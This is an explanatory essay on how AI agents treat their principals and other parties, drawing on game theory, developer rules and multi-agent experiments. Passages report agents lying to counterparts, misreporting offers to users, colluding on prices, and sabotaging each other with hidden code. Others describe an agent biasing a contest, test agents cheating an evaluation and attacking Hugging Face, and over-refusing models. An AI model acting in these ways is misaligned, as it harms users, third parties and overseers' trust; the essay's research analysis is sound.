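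| User picks caring | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| User picks conditional | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| User picks selfish | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent earns its user 1 against a conditional agent, while another conditional agent would earn its user 2. If both users pick conditional agents, neither gains by switching, even if both care only about themselves. A selfish agent still earns more than a conditional one against an agent that cares unconditionally, so a conditional agent is better only if its user expects to meet more conditional agents than unconditional ones.

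The commitment must be visible to other agents. Suppose a selfish agent pretends to be conditional, and other agents detect the pretence with probability q. Against a conditional agent, it earns 1 if detected and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2q. Pretending earns less than being conditional when q is above one half, the same threshold as for reputation. The commitment must also be credible, because a user who can secretly change the agent's instructions after the inspection has the same opportunity to cheat.

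A visible commitment can also help someone take a larger share. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben can share 10 hours of computer time if they agree, but get only 4 and 1 hours if they do not. If Ana sends an agent that will visibly refuse anything below 8 hours, and she cannot change its instructions, Ben does best to accept the remaining 2. But if Ben has already sent an agent that just as firmly refuses anything below 5, they both lose the deal. Strategic delegation therefore favours considerate agents only where consideration makes others cooperate.

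### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Developers make part of this choice for their users. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a published description of the values it wants them to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to and for whom it should act, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the companies that build products on its models, and the users of those products. On this view, Claude should not treat the car buyer's instructions as orders, but it should give weight to the buyer's interests.

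Claude should generally put safety and ethics above helpfulness. It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, although it may withhold information. In the car sale, Claude could decline to name the owner's minimum, but it could not invent a rival bidder. It should also refuse to help someone who has clearly shown that they intend to harm others, and refuse to cause severe or irreversible harm itself. If it declines part of a task, it should tell the user and not quietly do the job badly. This protects the principal, who can then find another agent.

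Askell and Carlsmith favour strict honesty partly because Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game". A lie that wins one user a better price could make other people less willing to believe Claude when it acts for the next user. Publishing Claude's rules might also work as a visible commitment, but only if Claude keeps to them. Anthropic accepts that its models' behaviour might not always match the rules, so a cautious counterpart would want evidence from tests as well.

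OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Outsiders' interests are covered mainly by harm minimisation and care. Harm minimisation includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, while care includes paying attention to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms.

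The change from earlier versions seems modest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already included the aim of preventing serious harm "to users or others". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

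OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen loyalty within limits, but they enforce those limits differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. It wants them instead to follow a chain of command that settles which instructions apply. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks for good judgement in cases that instructions don't cover, and Anthropic also sets some absolute prohibitions.

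### How loyal agents are in practice

A model trained to help whoever is talking to it may help the wrong person. Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks in which an agent receives private instructions from its principal and then talks to someone who uses probing questions, flattery or false urgency. An agent could fail by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that its principal was desperate, putting a secret into a document, or mishandling a third party's confidential information. It could also fail by refusing a legitimate request, such as when the principal asks for a summary of their own notes.

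Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, three failed in at least 53.6%, and one was in between. The three worst models mostly refused to do what their principals asked, and rarely betrayed them. The table shows how often each group made the two main kinds of mistake, on the original 36 tasks and on 24 tasks that Li and Shi wrote later.

| Group of models | Refused a legitimate request, original tasks | Leaked a secret, original tasks | Refused a legitimate request, later tasks | Leaked a secret, later tasks |
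|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 14% | 12% | 9% | 18% |
| Over-refusing | 67% | 3% | 82% | 1% |

Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty by giving models a prompt with seven rules, and by training small models to imitate a larger one that used the prompt. Both methods reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is structural, although their evidence covers only the methods they tried.

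Liu's benchmark measures how much a principal loses when its agent is disloyal. Its 1,764 scenarios, which include refunds, medical bills and flat deposits, use a scripted counterpart that exploits whatever the agent reveals. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit to the agent's messages, the agent captured nothing, because the counterpart offered exactly that limit and held to it. Liu deliberately made this counterpart harsher than current language models, which often fail to use such information.

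Liu then tested 17 open-weight models, most of them small and all with little or no reasoning. The models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model, and 48% of their agreements broke at least one duty to the principal. A platform that counted only completed deals would miss these breaches. However, Liu's headline score does not check whether the agent lied to the other side, so a strictly loyal but dishonest agent could score perfectly.

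*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour towards both sides. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including a car sale and the division of camping supplies. In half the runs, both agents worked from written instructions. In the other half, one agent could also consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal.

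Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average and tended to bargain harder. The gains were largest in simple contests over a price or a sum of money. The user's presence made no significant difference in the two games where both players could gain by trading items they valued differently. Part of the benefit came from the information users gave at the start, since a single opening conversation produced a 7.0% gain. A user who sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain.

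The user's presence also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misbehaved towards the other side, for example by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. In 14.3% of games, agents misbehaved towards their own users, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline to get the user's approval. Both problems persisted when the user sent only neutral messages.

Some of this misbehaviour may be simple error. Pan and colleagues count it as misbehaviour when an agent misstates the size of the other side's concession, and they used another language model to classify the behaviour. But the misbehaviour did not correlate with payoffs in these games, so a rule against such tactics would probably have cost users little. This weakens a common objection to loyalty within limits, that honesty costs the principal money.

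### When one side has a better agent

Even if every agent is loyal and honest, the result depends on how capable each one is. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each person had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

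Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. Participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed.

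The mixed markets showed a clear disadvantage for people with the smaller model:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals on average.
- Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12.
- Sales from an Opus seller to a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus.
- Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38. Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

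People did not seem to notice the difference between deals by Opus agents and deals by Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of these deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its sales or prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who wanted aggressive bargaining.

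The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. The gap seems likely to be wider where companies have more money at stake. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. It also describes an agent that bought a phone for $900 for someone who wanted to spend $500, a failure of loyalty that could happen without a skilled agent on the other side.

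Anthropic followed up with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this good for such a short conversation, but the agents still often misjudged which of two books someone would prefer. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly.

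Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first experiment, an agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions, so a user cannot make up for a weaker agent by telling it to try harder. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions designed to allocate resources fairly.

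The best argument for giving the other side's interests some weight is that a skilled agent may know its counterpart is making a mistake that the counterpart's principal will never discover. But an agent that corrected every such mistake would give its own user no benefit from its skill, and few people would pay for it. It might be more workable to forbid agents from exploiting obvious errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, while platforms try to ensure that everyone has access to a competent agent.

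### Firmness is not the same as hostility

An agent that concedes quickly does not necessarily help anyone, though it may look considerate. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between buyers and sellers, each with a secret price limit. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Both sides could accept the same price for 400 of the products, while the right outcome for the other 200 was no deal.

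The most successful model opened far above its costs as a seller and then conceded gradually. It captured the largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. The most accommodating model did worst as a buyer on both measures, and its quick concessions revealed how much it was willing to pay. The models date from 2025, and the prompt gave all of them expert bargaining advice, including to open aggressively, so the results are weaker evidence about how today's models would bargain without such advice.

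The results of a larger competition seem at first to contradict this. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 120,000 negotiations between the agents. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that warmer agents consistently did better. Aggressive agents sometimes won good terms, but more often ended without a deal.

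The two findings may concern different things, one an agent's offers and the other its tone, since a seller can ask for a high price in a friendly way. If so, the best representative is firm about its offers and pleasant towards the other side. Its courtesy would then show regard for outsiders without harming the principal's interests.

### One model for both sides

A single model can also serve both parties. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. One played a teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the other a small business owner who wanted it. For some pairs, the first agreement was final. For the others, a language model then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the first only if both accepted.

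Already having a deal gives people a reason to be open. A buyer who urgently needs the address will hide this while the price is undecided, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, the seller can't raise it without the buyer's consent. The buyer can then mention the deadline, and may learn that the seller also wants to finish quickly. If they can't agree on new terms, the original agreement stands, so neither has to accept a loss.

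Both people accepted the model's proposal in 87% of pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11) and thought the result fairer. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had not thought of. Older software for improving deals had much less success. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement ended up with a better one.

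Acceptance does not prove that both people gained, since some may have trusted the model without checking its proposal. The comparison group had no interview, so people may have felt more satisfied partly because someone had asked about their interests. Even so, the design avoids much of the conflict between loyalty and regard for the other side, because the model looks for improvements that both want and does not change how the money is divided. This also preserves any advantage that one side gained in the original negotiation.

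A model with duties to both parties could also be dangerous if someone misused it, because it holds both sides' secrets. Yang and Nyarko note the objection that, if digital platforms are treated as trustees, a company's duty to its users may conflict with its duty to its shareholders. Unlike their model, a commercial service might profit from what people tell it.

### Agreements at other people's expense

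Agents can be loyal to their principals and considerate to each other and still harm third parties. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

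Repetition explains why such prices can last. Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest of n sellers, and sellers with equal prices share the customers. In a single round, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, which drives the price down to about 10. Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, a high price earns the sellers a combined profit of G per round, and any price cut starts a permanent price war with no profits. A seller that keeps the price high expects G/n per round, and one that undercuts gets almost G once. The high price is stable if

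G / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ G, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Collusion is harder with more sellers, but still possible. Three sellers can sustain it if δ is at least two-thirds, and eight can if δ is at least 0.875. The sellers are again using grim trigger, but here customers pay for their cooperation.

Identical prices alone would not prove collusion, because competing sellers also end up charging the same price, close to their costs. How far the shared price stays above 10 matters more. The agents' explicit agreements in the private channel leave much less doubt about what they were doing.

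Economists had already found collusion in much simpler programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated sellers that learned prices by trial and error and could not communicate. They learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually return to high prices. They needed very long training to learn this, whereas Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. Language models were presumably trained on a lot of text about price wars and how to avoid them.

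Conditional agents do not solve this problem, and may make it worse. Suppose the two players in the standard game are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each seller gets 1 point more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but suppose their customers lose 3 points in total. An agent that cares about the other seller and ignores the customers will help keep prices high. It would oppose the arrangement only if it gave the customers' losses more than two-thirds of the weight it gave the sellers' gains.

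A rule against agreeing on prices would stop explicit deals, at some cost to the sellers who use the agents. Silent price matching is harder to prevent, because each agent can defend its price as a sensible response to the others' prices. A platform could show sellers each other's prices only after a delay, which would slow both matching and retaliation. But customers need current prices to compare offers, and a seller's agent could pose as a customer to see them.

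## What language-model agents do when their goals collide

Agents loyal to different principals may receive conflicting instructions. For example, three colleagues might each ask their own agent to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use and built an experiment around it, as part of the August 2026 study that also covered lying scouts and colluding sellers.

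### Three agents and one program

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. All three had to convert a Python program on a fourth, shared machine, each into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed 120 runs per model, for four hours each.

Every model quickly assumed, on little evidence, that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and planted harmful code, some of it disguised as another agent's work. An agent that finds its work overwritten may be facing a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions. As with the person who walks round the garden, the behaviour fits several motives, and the right response depends on which one is behind it.

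The researchers distinguished four outcomes:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refuse to take part any longer.
- Truce: all three agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- No settlement: the conflict is still going on when the run ends.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled.

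Truces usually began when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not attacking them. They left each other notes in the shared files, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background program it had hidden from the others.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended, so it can include runs in which the agents fought. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. If the shared machine had been running a real service, its customers might have noticed the fight long before the agents apologised.

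All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to reach an agreement. But similar agents can still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, Anthropic found that they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A run with models from three different companies would better show how strangers' agents interact.

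### Giving up the user's instructions

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner's version. The losers kept their word and handed over the program, which meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

There is a good case for holding a contest and honouring the result. No outcome could have satisfied all three users, and a contest does less damage than hours of sabotage. If the loser broke its promise, such agreements would be worthless in future.

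But the users never agreed to a contest. One of them may have wanted the program in Go because nobody on the team could maintain code in any other language, and a speed test does not measure that. The law requires human agents to stay within their authority, and the same duty seems to rule out staking a user's whole project on a contest the user doesn't know about.

In one run, the agent converting the program to Rust tried to bias the contest by looking for a test that would seem fair to the others but that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Stastny and colleagues identified this incentive for each side to propose only the principle that favours it.

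An agent can safely promise to stop fighting, since no user authorised the sabotage, but not to give up its task. The disagreement is between the three users, who can probably settle it in a few minutes once they know about it, so the better truce is for the agents to stop and ask them. A contest seems defensible only if nobody can reach the users, waiting would be harmful and the result is easy to reverse.

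### Agents that sacrificed their own task

The i24NEWS item *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (November 2026) described agents that gave up their own chance of success to help a group. The evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat on the test. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own run or make them fail, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

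The investigation confirms that this happened, but also that many of the volunteers had little to lose. They had already seen an answer and wrongly believed that this would disqualify them. An agent that thinks its own score is zero loses nothing by helping, so any caring coefficient above zero is enough to make it help. Even an agent with a full point to lose would need a coefficient of only 0.005 if it expected to gain a point for each of 200 others. These sacrifices are therefore very weak evidence of how much the agents cared.

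Some volunteers also gave in to pressure. Some agents looked for recruits among those that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to. Another, which had come up with one of the risky experiments, removed its own version shortly before finishing because it might have spoiled the agent's result.

METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work, and many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". But helping the group was usually also in an agent's own interest. The investigators used AI tools to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The tools labelled 97 as wanting access to the scoring system or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

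The agents' concern for each other did not extend to Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this very rarely stopped them.

Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University quoted by i24NEWS, suggests three possible reasons for the sacrifices. Developers train models to be agreeable, so they may eventually give in to persistent requests. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards a group of agents for a shared result. A version of the third explanation has some support. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson says OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more inclined to defer to other agents.

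The behaviour may not be typical of models that people use, because the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Sharing something that can run out

Agents can also hurt each other's chances without hostility, by taking too much. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. Each agent had a reason to ask more often than the others, and they all set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs were accepted, or about one in every 20,000 requests.

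Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that programs gathering training data for language models accidentally overloaded some small code-hosting websites.

GovSim is the best-known test of whether language models can show restraint. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the fishery collapsed for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers every time and each gets 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

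Most of the models used up the shared resource almost at once. Each model completed 15 runs across three equivalent scenarios, about a lake, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Smaller models never kept it going that long. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the full 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

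Adding one sentence to each agent's memory made resources last four months longer on average. The sentence told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This applies what philosophers call universalisation, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The sentence also stated the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to work it out. That may account for much of the improvement, because when the models chose alone, they picked a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Poor arithmetic and planning were probably a bigger problem for many of these agents than greed.

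GovSim's models are now very old, but newer ones still have trouble when resources are tight. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve of up to 60 kWh. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going and could not communicate with the others. Together they needed 11 kWh from the reserve every night. The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied the regrowth rate. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average.

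| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents managed well as long as the reserve could replace what they needed. In the last row, the reserve fell 1.83 kWh short each round. The agents could have closed the gap if each had used about half a kilowatt-hour less, under 5% of its nightly demand. Instead, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve within 24 rounds and then had to rely on the outside grid.

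Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Such users preserve the reserve, because they will need it later, if they value each round 5% less than the one before, but they drain it much as the models did if they value each round 10% less. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain why the models drained the reserve. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, but they could also have misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate.

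### Voting on who has to leave

Communication and rules might prevent this kind of collapse. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended the GovSim lake so that agents could write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under them. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it ran short with no savings. Rehm tested eight models, five times each, and counted a run as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

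When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five, and the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents had recognised the problem, since laws that removed a named member were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. Two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5%. When the models had more time to reason, they passed more removal laws, and all 11 successes involved removing someone. When the group started with a stock of 100 units, it could feed everyone, and ten of the 11 successes kept all five members. A shortage of 7 units a round would use up 84 units in 12 rounds, so the stock was large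 enough if the agents voted to share it.

Reasoning and spare resources thus produced the same success rate, but the agents avoided sacrificing a member only when they had spare resources. A benchmark that reported only the success rate would not show this difference.

### Hundreds of agents

These experiments involve only a few agents. To study larger groups, Willis and colleagues asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They told each model to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Running a program takes much less computation than asking a language model for every move, and a developer can read the program before using it.

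The programs played three social dilemmas for 20 rounds. In the first, a player could contribute 1 point to a pool that was doubled and shared equally. In the second, everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players shared a resource that regrew. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

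| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled pool | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Half must contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Regrowing resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of the collapse in the first game occurs because contributing returns less to a player in a larger group. A player that contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. Those small groups do very well, and other users copy them.

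The simulation left out most of what might help. The agents were anonymous and could not talk to each other, and users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about risks rather than a forecast, and suggest reputation systems, communication or limits on what agents can do.

Asking agents to behave well may not be enough. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for scarce resources, such as cheap computing time with a paid option to jump the queue. Some agents repeatedly took the cheap capacity and crowded out the rest, and in another setting agents left the demanding work to others. Warnings against such behaviour often failed when agents still benefited from it and nothing in the environment prevented it.

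### Whether more capable models are more considerate

Some results suggest that more capable models cooperate better. In the conflict over the program, the newest model reached a truce almost every time, and in GovSim the largest models did best. A 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, points the other way. Its title sums up its finding that reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games". In the energy experiment, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

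Both sets of results make sense if better reasoning mainly helps a model find what serves its objective. In a single round of the standard game, a model that has to maximise its own score is more likely to defect if it reasons well. In CoopEval, for instance, nearly every model defected until contracts or other mechanisms made cooperation worthwhile.

The fight over the program has different incentives. Suppose an agent gets 3 points for finishing its conversion and 0 otherwise. If the fight never ends, all three agents get 0. If they hold a contest that each is equally likely to win, each gets 1 point on average, so even a selfish agent should prefer the contest to endless sabotage. The older models may have kept fighting because they didn't consider what the others were trying to do, which is Anthropic's explanation.

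A truce is therefore weak evidence of concern for others. Stronger evidence comes from the runs where a Mythos agent had already locked the others out and could have kept its 3 points, but restored their access. This looks like consideration, although the agent may also have expected its user to object to the lockout. Repeating the experiment with a way of winning that takes little effort and that nobody is likely to notice would be one way to find out.

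Anthropic concludes that capability and regard for others are separate qualities, partly because more capable models can take forceful action faster. Another of its experiments, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, supports this view. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and most of their changes did not reach the finished game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such clashes, but mainly because each kept to its own files rather than cooperating. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

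### Objections to these tests

Cecilia Tilli doubts that experiments like these can show how advanced agents will behave. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she gives four reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much to generalise, while in complex ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they have probably read about the classic games in training.
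- Models that pursue goals weakly may cooperate only because they are bad at strategy, which gives false reassurance.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

In a separate part of his study, Rehm held a law fixed and changed only how he presented it to the voters. A law that removed a member passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because the results depend so much on presentation, they do not show that the agents have a stable attitude to sacrifice.

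The worry that agents pursue their goals weakly fits GovSim and the models in "Cooperation Without Adaptation" that contributed whether or not doing so helped. It now seems less serious for the strongest agents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued their aims for days, and those in the fight over the program often pursued theirs too hard.

Tilli instead proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps promises that turn out to be against its interests, how well it predicts others' reactions, whether it favours some partners for no good reason, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how strongly a given agent shows it. They can test a single property in many short, varied tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording and harder for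 a model to recognise the test.

One property on the list is what an agent assumes about others it doesn't know. The fight over the program may have depended on this assumption. Researchers could show a model dozens of small incidents, such as an overwritten file or a cancelled job, and record how often it suspects hostility. They could then check whether less suspicious models reach truces sooner. Tilli accepts using whole scenarios in this way, to confirm predictions based on agents' properties. She acknowledges that her approach could fail if the list omits or misdefines an important property.

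Anderson, who also works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues for relying on whole scenarios more than that, because a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe. In 2025, hackers used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and handed these to other copies of Claude, whose individual work raised no alarm. In the more innocent example of the energy reserve, no single withdrawal was unreasonable, and an evaluator who looked at one agent's decisions would have found little to object to.

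Deference can also be good in one group and bad in another. An agent that readily sets its own task aside for the group will help end a fight over a program, but it will be easier to recruit for an attack on another company. Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist such influence may become so attached to their own goals that they take extreme action. A developer could not predict from a deference score which of these will happen, because that depends on what the other agents want and whether anyone outside the group would be harmed.
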